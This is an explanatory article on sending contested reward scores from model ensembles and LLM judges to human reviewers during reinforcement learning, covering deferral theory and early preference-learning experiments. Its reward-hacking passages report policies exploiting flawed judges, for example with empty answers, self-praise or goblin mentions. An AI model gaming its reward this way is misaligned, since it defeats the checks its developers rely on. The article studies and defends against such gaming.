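# Sending uncertain reward judgments to human reviewers during reinforcement learning

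## How reward judgments are made and passed to a reviewer

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, receives a numerical rating called the reward, and changes so that highly rated attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after the initial training on text to make a model more helpful or better at reasoning. For arithmetic or code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. No such check exists for medical advice or essays, and even a small research run produces tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to rate. Other models therefore do most of the scoring, and some of their scores are wrong.

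One remedy is to have several models score each output and to send the outputs they disagree on to a human reviewer. Researchers call this handoff "deferral".

### The training loop

The model in training is called the policy, and a single output it produces for a prompt is a rollout. A scorer assigns the rollout a reward, and an optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes this adjustment as the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the rollout more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the rollout was. The adjustment makes the rollout more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative. This process repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

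Lambert notes that nobody can write people's preferences down as an exact formula, so the scorer has to stand in for them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how to learn preferences from comparisons, in experiments with video games and simulated robots. While the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, contractors compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and a reward model was fitted to all the comparisons so far. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

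### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data hold no scores, only records of which of two responses a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice, and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss. If the model scored A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A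 and 1.31 if they chose B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. This affects how one should measure disagreement between reward models.

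### LLM judges and rubrics

The other common scorer is an LLM judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to grade outputs. The prompt often includes a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a set of criteria for assessing performance on several dimensions. Rubrics are written in ordinary prose, so a vague criterion makes it unclear what the reward measures.

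Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each prompt in medicine and science. In one version, the judge answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric had one item of each kind, a response that satisfied only the essential and optional items would earn 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating gave better results overall, but the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

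### Rewards within a group

A score of 6 means little until one compares it with what else the policy could have produced. Training algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the policy answer each prompt several times and computes

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

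A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and skips the division. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the RLOO advantage as the average difference between one rollout's reward and each of the others. The update needs only these differences, so a scorer or reviewer limited to comparing two responses is still useful.

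In GRPO, one wrong reward also affects the whole group, because it changes the mean that every rollout is compared against. Wrongly accepting a rollout does the most harm when good answers are rarest. Take a group of eight rollouts that a judge either accepts or rejects. If the judge wrongly accepts one and rejects the other seven, GRPO gives the bad rollout an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts five others as well, the advantage is about 0.5. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against judges that accepted some empty answers, such as a lone bracket, as correct solutions to mathematics problems. An accepted trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones, and the policies adopted such tricks only on hard prompts.

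### Ensembles and measures of disagreement

An ensemble is a set of reward models or judges that score the same output. Its members may share a design but differ in their training data, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, who fitted each member to a different random sample of the comparisons. Members may also come from different companies. Their disagreement is the spread of their scores, and there are two usual ways to measure it.

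The variance uses every score. For K scorers it is

variance = sum of (score − mean score)² / (K − 1)

The range is the highest rating minus the lowest. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) divide it by the widest gap the scale allows. If two judges rate a rollout 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, their disagreement is 2 / 4, or 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.30 in one of the paper's main set-ups. The range is simple to explain to a reviewer, but in a larger ensemble one judge's outlying rating can determine it.

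Raw scores from reward models are harder to compare than scores from judges on a common scale. Two reward models may rank every pair of responses identically and still return scores ten points apart, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not fix the overall level of the scores. Xu and colleagues warn that high variance in raw scores may therefore reflect only equivalent solutions to the same training problem. Measuring disagreement on the difference between two responses' scores avoids this problem, because the arbitrary level cancels out.

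### Ignorance and real division

High disagreement among the scorers does not by itself show that a human label would help. The scorers may lack data on similar outputs, which a label would supply. Statisticians call this reducible uncertainty epistemic. But people may also disagree about the output themselves, and another label would not settle that. This irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a paper on content moderation, treats the distinction as foundational and describes ensemble disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

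Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separated a judge's ignorance from the randomness of what it judges in an experiment with 500 three-sided dice. An LLM judge saw a description of each die, sometimes detailed and sometimes empty, and predicted how it would fall. Lail then revealed actual rolls, which stood in for human labels. As the rolls came in, the estimate of the judge's ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

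The result was more qualified with real human judgments. Lail used 3,113 sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people on whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Sending the tenth of items with the highest estimated ignorance for labelling removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the tenth with the highest total uncertainty. But picking the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so most of the gain came from counting labels. That method isn't available in reinforcement learning, because every rollout is new and has no labels to count.

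*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings of the same item frequently fall into separate, polarised clusters. A single reviewer who settles such a case gives only one opinion from a divided population, and recording it as the correct answer hides the disagreement. Collecting several ratings per case would reveal the disagreement but cost several times as much.

### One deferral cycle

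Suppose a policy produces two responses to a prompt, A and B, and five reward models score both. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Response B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A minus B | 2 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

Three models score A higher than B, and two score B higher. The disagreement is the variance of the bottom row, which is 4.5, and the range of that row is 5. If the third model scored everything ten points higher, the variance for A alone would rise from 2.5 to 32.5, but the bottom row would not change.

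The system next compares the disagreement with a threshold, say 2. Pairs below the threshold keep their automatic scores, but this pair is above it, so it joins a queue for human review. A lower threshold sends more pairs to people, and the best setting depends on how much a wrong reward harms training compared with the effort a review takes.

Without deferral, the average scores would decide. RLOO would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and the policy would shift towards A. (GRPO would give +0.71 and −0.71. In a group of two, its division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so a wrong verdict on a near tie costs as much as one on a landslide.)

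Now a reviewer reads both responses and prefers B. The system must turn this verdict into a reward difference to use it. Xu and colleagues convert a stronger model's verdicts by assigning the winner a high probability and solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the reward difference, and the same method works for a person's verdicts. A probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points, so A now receives −2.2 and B +2.2, which reverses the direction of the update. If the reviewer had called a tie, the gap would be zero and neither response would gain. Christiano and colleagues also let people say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data.

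The last step adds the comparison to the reward models' training data. After the next refit, the models should disagree less about similar pairs, provided that they disagreed because they lacked relevant training data. Earlier systems have mostly used labels either to train the reward model or to update the policy directly, but not both. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on human labels, which affected the policy only through that model. Xu and colleagues used each verdict directly in the policy update but did not train the reward model on it, though they suggest doing so, and also suggest sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators. Using a label in the update means that the rollout must wait for its reviewer or training must continue without it.

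### Reward hacking

Errors in the reward do more harm than random errors would, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and say hacking occurs when training increases the bias while quality stalls or falls. They produced hacking deliberately by adding a bonus for self-praise to a judge's scores. A small model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without the bonus but fell to 36.1 with it. Hacking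 also happens by accident. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to bring them up. An ensemble can catch such a flaw if only some members have it, but errors that all members share survive, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes.

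### Three answers to a contested score

When the members of an ensemble disagree, a developer can ask a person, as Christiano and colleagues did, or a stronger model, which is faster than a person but costs more than the original scorer. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The developer can also proceed without a reviewer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers scores as uncertainty grows, and Liu and colleagues drop a contested rollout by setting its advantage to zero.

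The choice between these answers depends on four questions:

- Does disagreement reveal which rewards are wrong? All three answers assume that it does, at least better than chance.
- Do people judge the deferred cases better than the automatic scorer, or than a stronger model? If they do not, their time buys nothing.
- Does deferral work in medical practice, where doctors and software already share the reading of scans?
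- What do a heavy workload and visible AI advice do to the reviewers' own judgment?

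## The theory of when to defer a judgment

The threshold of 2 in the example above was arbitrary. A good threshold depends on how often the reviewer is right, how much harm a wrong reward does, and how much a review costs. Researchers have studied how to choose such thresholds since the 1950s for classifiers, programs that assign each case one of several labels. A scorer that picks the better of two responses is a classifier with two labels, so their results apply to it.

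### Chow's rule

In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered machines that read printed characters, some of them badly printed. Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss, including the option of refusing to name the character.

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c, and let r be the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong. Guessing then costs r on average, and refusing always costs c. The cheaper choice is to

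abstain when r > c

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this form of the rule to Chow's 1970 work. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two labels. With c = 0.2, for example, the classifier answers "positive" if that label's probability is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the estimates have to be accurate only near the thresholds. If c is 0.5 or more, the classifier never abstains, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

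For a reward model, c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong reward. If a review costs a fifth as much as a wrong reward, the rule defers every pair in which the higher-scoring response has less than an 80% chance of being better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those are the pairs whose scores differ by less than 1.4 points.

All this depends on a good estimate of r. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports that using a separate threshold for each class gave better results on remote-sensing images. By the same logic, a reward model that is overconfident about long responses would need a stricter threshold for them.

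### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are often hard to put into numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is unclear what a handover should cost relative to a driving error. Selective classification avoids the problem by setting a target for the error rate or the workload instead. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a classifier that may abstain by two quantities:

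coverage = kept cases / all cases

selective risk = errors among the kept cases / kept cases

If a reward model is given 1,000 pairs, defers 200 and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. The deferred pairs don't count towards the risk, whatever happens to them.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage, the classifier keeps every answer, and the risk is its ordinary error rate. As coverage falls, the risk also falls if the classifier rejects its wrong answers first. If the confidence measure is useless, the risk stays flat because the classifier rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate.

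Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, a standard test called CIFAR-10:

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on kept images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

Giving up the first 4% of the images lowered the error rate by 1.6 points. Between the last two rows, giving up another 6% lowered it by only 0.6 points. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) attributes this pattern of diminishing returns to Chow. The most doubtful cases are given up first, so each further batch contains fewer errors to remove.

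Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also comes with a guarantee. It takes a trained classifier and a sample of cases with known answers, tries several confidence thresholds, and calculates for each one an upper bound on the error rate among the kept cases. The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing no errors in n kept cases would be (1 − b)ⁿ. With 500 cases, this chance falls to one in a thousand at b = 1.4%, so 1.4% is the bound at 99.9% confidence. (The full method allows for having tried several thresholds, which makes its bound slightly looser.)

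The guarantee covers the average error rate on the kept cases, not any single judgment or the deferred set. It holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If the confidence measure is poor, the bound is still valid but may stay far above the target.

A developer can fix a price per review, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which keeps the cases whose chance of error is below some threshold and defers the rest. They also showed that the system doesn't need the exact chance of error, only a score that ranks cases by it. The variance of an ensemble could therefore serve as this score, provided that cases with higher variance have a higher chance of error.

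That order can be poor in practice. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a network's ordinary confidence with the variance of its answers over repeated runs, switching off random units each time to imitate an ensemble. When they used each measure to keep 60% of the images in ImageNet, a larger collection, the error rate on the kept images was 10% with ordinary confidence and more than 20% with the variance.

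In one idealised setting, deferring on disagreement provably catches every error. El-Yaniv and Wiener take all the classifiers of a given type that fit the training labels perfectly, and defer every case on which these are not unanimous. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes and that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers of that type. The true rule is then among the classifiers being compared, so a unanimous answer is always right. Reward ensembles meet neither condition, because preference labels are noisy and the members may all share an error. The method can also defer a very large share of cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which, with linear classifiers, it defers every case.

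### Taking the reviewer into account

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every refusal. This is reasonable if the refused cases go to someone who is equally reliable on all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a case where that assumption fails. A program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is often wrong about tumours without pigment. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising those, the program should answer even when its prediction is uncertain.

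Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed cost with the reviewer's own loss, and called the approach learning to defer. For each case the system pays

(1 − s) × loss of the model's answer + s × (loss of the reviewer's answer + cost of review)

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it keeps the case. They proved that abstaining at a fixed cost is the special case in which the reviewer's loss never varies.

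Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for a loss of this kind. Let each wrong answer cost 1 and each review cost c. Keeping a case x then costs 1 − P(model right | x) on average, and deferring it costs 1 − P(reviewer right | x) + c. Deferral is cheaper when

P(reviewer right | x) − c > P(model right | x)

If the reviewer is always right, the first probability is 1 and the inequality reduces to Chow's rule. The reviewer may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's history, but the system only has to estimate how often the reviewer is right on cases that look like x.

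### Why low confidence is not enough

Suppose the cases fall into two equal halves, with these invented accuracies:

| | Model | Reviewer | Reviewer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence half | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| High-confidence half | 80% | 95% | +15 points |

The model alone is right on 70% of all cases, and the reviewer alone on 75%. Deferring the low-confidence half to the reviewer gives (55 + 80) / 2, or 67.5%, which is worse than using the model alone. Even deferring a random half would be better, at 72.5%. Deferring the high-confidence half gives (60 + 95) / 2, or 77.5%, which is better than either the model or the reviewer alone.

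Preference data could well produce such numbers. Suppose the correct answer is whatever most people prefer, and people split 55 to 45 on every pair in the low-confidence half. A reviewer picked at random then agrees with the majority 55% of the time, however carefully they read. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons might predict the majority's choice more often than the reviewer does. The high-confidence half could contain responses with flaws that a person would notice but the reward model misses. An ensemble would probably disagree about the closely split pairs and agree about the flawed ones, so it would send the reviewer the half where human review helps less. The size of the human advantage on real deferred cases therefore has to be measured.

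### Spending a fixed review budget

Many developers have a fixed number of reviewer hours and no clear price for a review. Each deferral changes the expected number of correct answers by P(reviewer right) − P(model right), so the best plan is to defer the cases with the largest difference first and stop when the hours run out or the difference falls to zero.

In the example, suppose the reviewer has time for 30% of the cases. Reviewing cases only from the high-confidence half raises accuracy from 70% to 74.5%, while reviewing the model's least confident cases lowers it to 68.5%. Even with time for 70% of the cases, the reviewer should see only the high-confidence half, because the reviewer is less accurate than the model on the rest.

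*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) derives the best rule under a budget with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty on each review. The penalty is just large enough to keep deferrals within the budget, and the system defers a case if the reviewer's advantage exceeds it. Over a long and stable stream of cases, a budget and a fixed penalty per review therefore lead to the same threshold, though a threshold, unlike a quota, lets the workload vary from batch to batch. Another option is to build workload limits into training, as in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), where limits of 55% and 65% on the share of cases sent to people produce a coverage of about 40%.

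Ranking by accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful, but under GRPO a wrong acceptance is most harmful when good answers are rare. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss allows the penalty for an error to vary from case to case, so a developer can multiply the reviewer's accuracy advantage by the harm a wrong reward would do. An advantage of 5 points on a prompt where errors do four times the usual harm then ranks above an advantage of 15 points on an ordinary prompt.

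### Learning the rule from examples

To apply the rule, a system must estimate how often the reviewer would be right on a new case. It can learn this from past cases that have both a known answer and a recorded verdict. If each error adds 1 to the learning-to-defer loss, training a neural network to minimise that loss directly is difficult. A tiny change to the network's weights usually alters no decision, so the loss stays the same and the gradient gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss.

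Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra label. If the choice is between responses A and B, the network outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for A, B and "defer". The surrogate loss for a training case is

−log p(correct label) − log p(defer)

with the second term included only if the reviewer was right. Cases that the reviewer got wrong therefore train the network to answer for itself.

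This loss is minimised when each label's output is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the reviewer's chance of being right, and the output for "defer" is q / (1 + q). In the low-confidence half of the example, the outputs are 0.39 for the favoured response, 0.26 for the other and 0.35 for deferral, so the system correctly keeps the case. In the high-confidence half they are 0.41, 0.10 and 0.49, so it correctly defers.

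A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss. Some plausible surrogates are not consistent. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their extension of the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained with this loss never deferred. The classifier's training loss shrank towards zero while the reviewer's loss stayed constant, so deferral always looked worse.

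Consistency also has limits, because it concerns unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss two properties that are more informative about real networks:

- Realizable H-consistency applies to a restricted family of models, called H. If some model in the family has zero deferral loss, then minimising the surrogate within the family also achieves zero. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate lacks this property. Mao and colleagues constructed surrogates that have it for several reviewers.
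- An H-consistency bound applies when training stops short of the minimum, and limits how far the real loss can then be from its best value.

Such bounds can be loose. For a standard surrogate with costs between 0 and 1 and an unrestricted network, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of 2√u, where u is the surrogate's distance from its minimum. At u = 0.01, the cost per case could still be up to 0.2 higher than with the best decisions.

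A simpler approach trains one model to judge the cases and another to predict when the reviewer is right, then defers when the reviewer looks more reliable. This is consistent too, but it needs more data. Mozannar and Sontag compared the approaches on 2,000 training images with a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Their joint method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two separate models. In another experiment, they used real annotations to simulate an average human annotator, who was right on 95.2% of the images. The joint system was right on 96.3% and deferred about half of the images.

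The joint method also lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the reviewer is weak. A developer who uses another company's LLM judge can't retrain it and can only learn when to defer. Mao and colleagues call this the two-stage setting. In both settings, reviewers must also label some cases the system would normally keep, or the system can't learn where they have an advantage. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) finds that a system can learn a good deferral rule with substantially fewer expert queries.

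### Several reviewers and their fees

A contested score can go to a stronger model or to a person. In the setting of Montreuil and colleagues, the best choice is the judge with the lowest expected loss plus fee. For example, on one kind of case the original scorer might be wrong 30% of the time with no fee, a stronger model 20% of the time with a fee of 0.02, and a person 10% of the time with a fee of 0.15. The totals are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.25, so the case should go to the stronger model. If the person were wrong only 2% of the time, their total would be 0.17 and the case should go to them.

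Montreuil and colleagues also let the system buy information for the judge, such as a retrieved document. The document is worth buying if it lowers the judge's expected loss by more than its fee. With this addition, one natural surrogate, the product of a loss for choosing the judge and a loss for choosing the information, becomes inconsistent. In their example, one judge has a loss of 0.10 without the document and 0.90 with it, while a rival has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best decision is to use the first judge and skip the document. But one version of the surrogate scores each judge by 2√(loss without × loss with), which gives 0.60 for the first judge and 0.40 for the rival. The system picks the rival because the first judge's score includes its high loss with the document, even though the system could skip the document.

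Giving the whole decision to either the model or the person can be a mistake. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct. The model knows one fact and the person can supply the other. If each has to guess the missing fact at even odds, each is right half the time, and no deferral rule can improve on that. A model that receives the person's fact as an input is always right. In reward scoring, a developer could ask a reviewer whether a cited study exists and leave the rest of the grading to the model.

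### Assumptions that training breaks

Most of this theory assumes a fixed stream of cases, a fixed reviewer and immediate answers, but any of these assumptions can fail in reinforcement learning.

The policy changes with every update, and the stream of rollouts changes with it, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, calculated on early rollouts, doesn't apply to later ones. Reward hacking makes this worse, because reviewers don't see the errors that the scorer makes with high confidence. Suppose 0.1% of early rollouts contain a trick that reliably gets a wrong score with high confidence. A calibration sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no examples. If the policy then learns to use the trick in half of its rollouts, about half of the kept judgments will be wrong.

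A developer can recalibrate on fresh rollouts, but the new labels must include some judgments that the system would not have deferred. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without such labels. Its system learns how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence, but sees the correct answer only when it defers. After a few lucky answers at one level, a simple estimate of accuracy may be too high. The system then accepts every answer at that level and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. It still assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, which would not hold if the policy changes.

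Reviewers change as well. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine image annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. Their version of the rule uses the reviewer's accuracy at time t:

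defer when P_t(reviewer right | x) ≥ P(model right | x)

If the accuracy of the reviewer in the example fell from 95% to 75% on the high-confidence half, the system should stop deferring until it recovered. Mou and colleagues estimate current accuracy with a network that tracks whether the reviewer's recent verdicts were correct. In tests with simulated reviewers, this worked better than ignoring changes over time. The method requires someone to check the verdicts afterwards, which is difficult for preference judgments because they have no answer key. The available reviewers may also change, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) develops a method that learns during operation which reviewer suits each case.

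Finally, reviews take time. Saketos and colleagues place deferred cases in a queue and add a penalty for every round that a case waits. Deferring is worthwhile only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the review fee plus the penalty for the extra waiting. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per case per round, and the reviewer finishes a case in half of the rounds. If no more cases arrive, their formula gives a total waiting penalty of 0.02 for adding a case to an empty queue and 0.22 for adding one to a queue of ten. Ignoring the fee, a judgment with a 10% chance of error is worth deferring when the queue is empty but not when ten cases are waiting. In their tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered every case before the next round, but it was essential once a backlog formed.

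During training, a delay also makes the reviewer's verdict less useful. The policy keeps changing, and by the time the verdict arrives, the policy may no longer produce responses like the one under review.

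## The case for asking people

A reviewer's verdict can help train the reward model even if it arrives too late to correct the reward for the rollout under review. This is much of the reason to ask people, since a better reward model changes the scores of every similar rollout that follows, while correcting one rollout changes only one small step of training.

People are also worth asking because a reward model is meant to predict which response people would prefer. When an ensemble's predictions disagree, a person's answer shows that preference directly, whereas a stronger model can only predict it. This argument is strongest for tone, taste or helpfulness, which are judged only by people's preferences. It is weaker for mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks.

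People can notice problems that a written reward misses. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot on a hand-written reward for walking, and it reached the maximum score while using only one leg. A robot trained instead on 200 human comparisons used both legs. The hand-written reward had no rule against one-legged walking, but a person can see the problem by watching the clips.

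People can also demonstrate or correct behavior as well as judge it. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) let people teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task, pushing it to correct part of a motion, or ranking its attempts. They trained an ensemble of reward models to score the person's motion higher than slight variations of it. The robot can also ask for a ranking of motions that it generates to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. A reviewer of text could similarly edit a poor response, and the edited and original versions would form a new preference pair.

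### The original system

The scheme goes back to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a policy, collected contractors' comparisons of one- to two-second clips and fitted reward models, all at the same time. The policy kept training on the current reward while contractors compared clips, so a label affected later behaviour but never the update for the labelled clip. This avoids delays, but the reward keeps changing during training, so they chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward.

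The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it would show. Three reward models each predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the system sent contractors the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The rate of questions then fell and had halved after two million time steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early on while saving some labels for behaviour that appeared later in training. In the Atari games, the reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels still influenced them after the total had grown large.

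The contractors made 700 comparisons for a typical robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Labelling took between 30 minutes and five hours. Robot policies trained with 700 labels came close to policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also tested simulated labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the robot task. On a four-legged robot, human labels did better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In Atari, human labels often did only about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Possible reasons for the gap include mistakes, differences between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

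The method also taught behaviour that had no score. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. The contractors needed only a few seconds per pair, but a reviewer might need five minutes to compare two long medical answers from a language model. At that pace, 5,000 labels would take about 417 hours, so it matters much more which pairs the reviewer sees.

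### Why the labels must keep coming

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the human labels at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy moved on to behaviour that the labels did not cover. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. This did not significantly improve learning in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still improving. In three games the result was much worse because the policies found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.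 Persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, exploits received bad labels soon after they became common.

This is good evidence for labelling during training, but it is not evidence for choosing the pairs by disagreement, because Ibarz and colleagues picked their clips at random. Random choice works against a loophole because a policy that has found one uses it often. If a fifth of all clips show the exploit, a random pair has a 36% chance of containing at least one of them. Disagreement would miss the exploit if every reward model shared the flaw, which is one more reason to send reviewers some uncontested rollouts too. (Most labels in these experiments came from a program that knew the game score. A person might overlook an exploit that such a program would always mark down.)

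New labels can also correct the rewards given to past behaviour. PEBBLE stores old behaviour, trains on it repeatedly, and recalculates all the stored rewards each time the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues found that this recalculation significantly improved learning on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward in three movement tasks. A version of the 2017 method did not match its own reference policy, even with more comparisons. An algorithm that discards each rollout after its update has no old rollouts to rescore, so a late label can help only by improving the scores of later ones.

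### Does choosing by disagreement beat choosing at random?

The best question is the one whose answer would improve the policy most. Finding it would require predicting how the policy would behave after further training on each possible answer, which takes far too much computation. Disagreement is a substitute that takes much less. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation, and in their tests with simulated labels it performed worse than random choice in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it because it did not improve on random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model.

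PEBBLE's results were more favourable, though they depended on the task. Lee and colleagues compared choosing pairs at random with two ways of choosing uncertain pairs. One picked the pairs whose predictions varied most across three reward models, and the other picked those whose predictions had the highest entropy, meaning they were closest to 50-50. A program gave the answers in place of people. Both methods beat random choice on Quadruped, but neither helped on two simpler robots. With a robot arm, the method made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window, but choosing uncertain pairs was generally better for harder tasks. One plausible reason is that almost any set of pairs can teach a simple reward.

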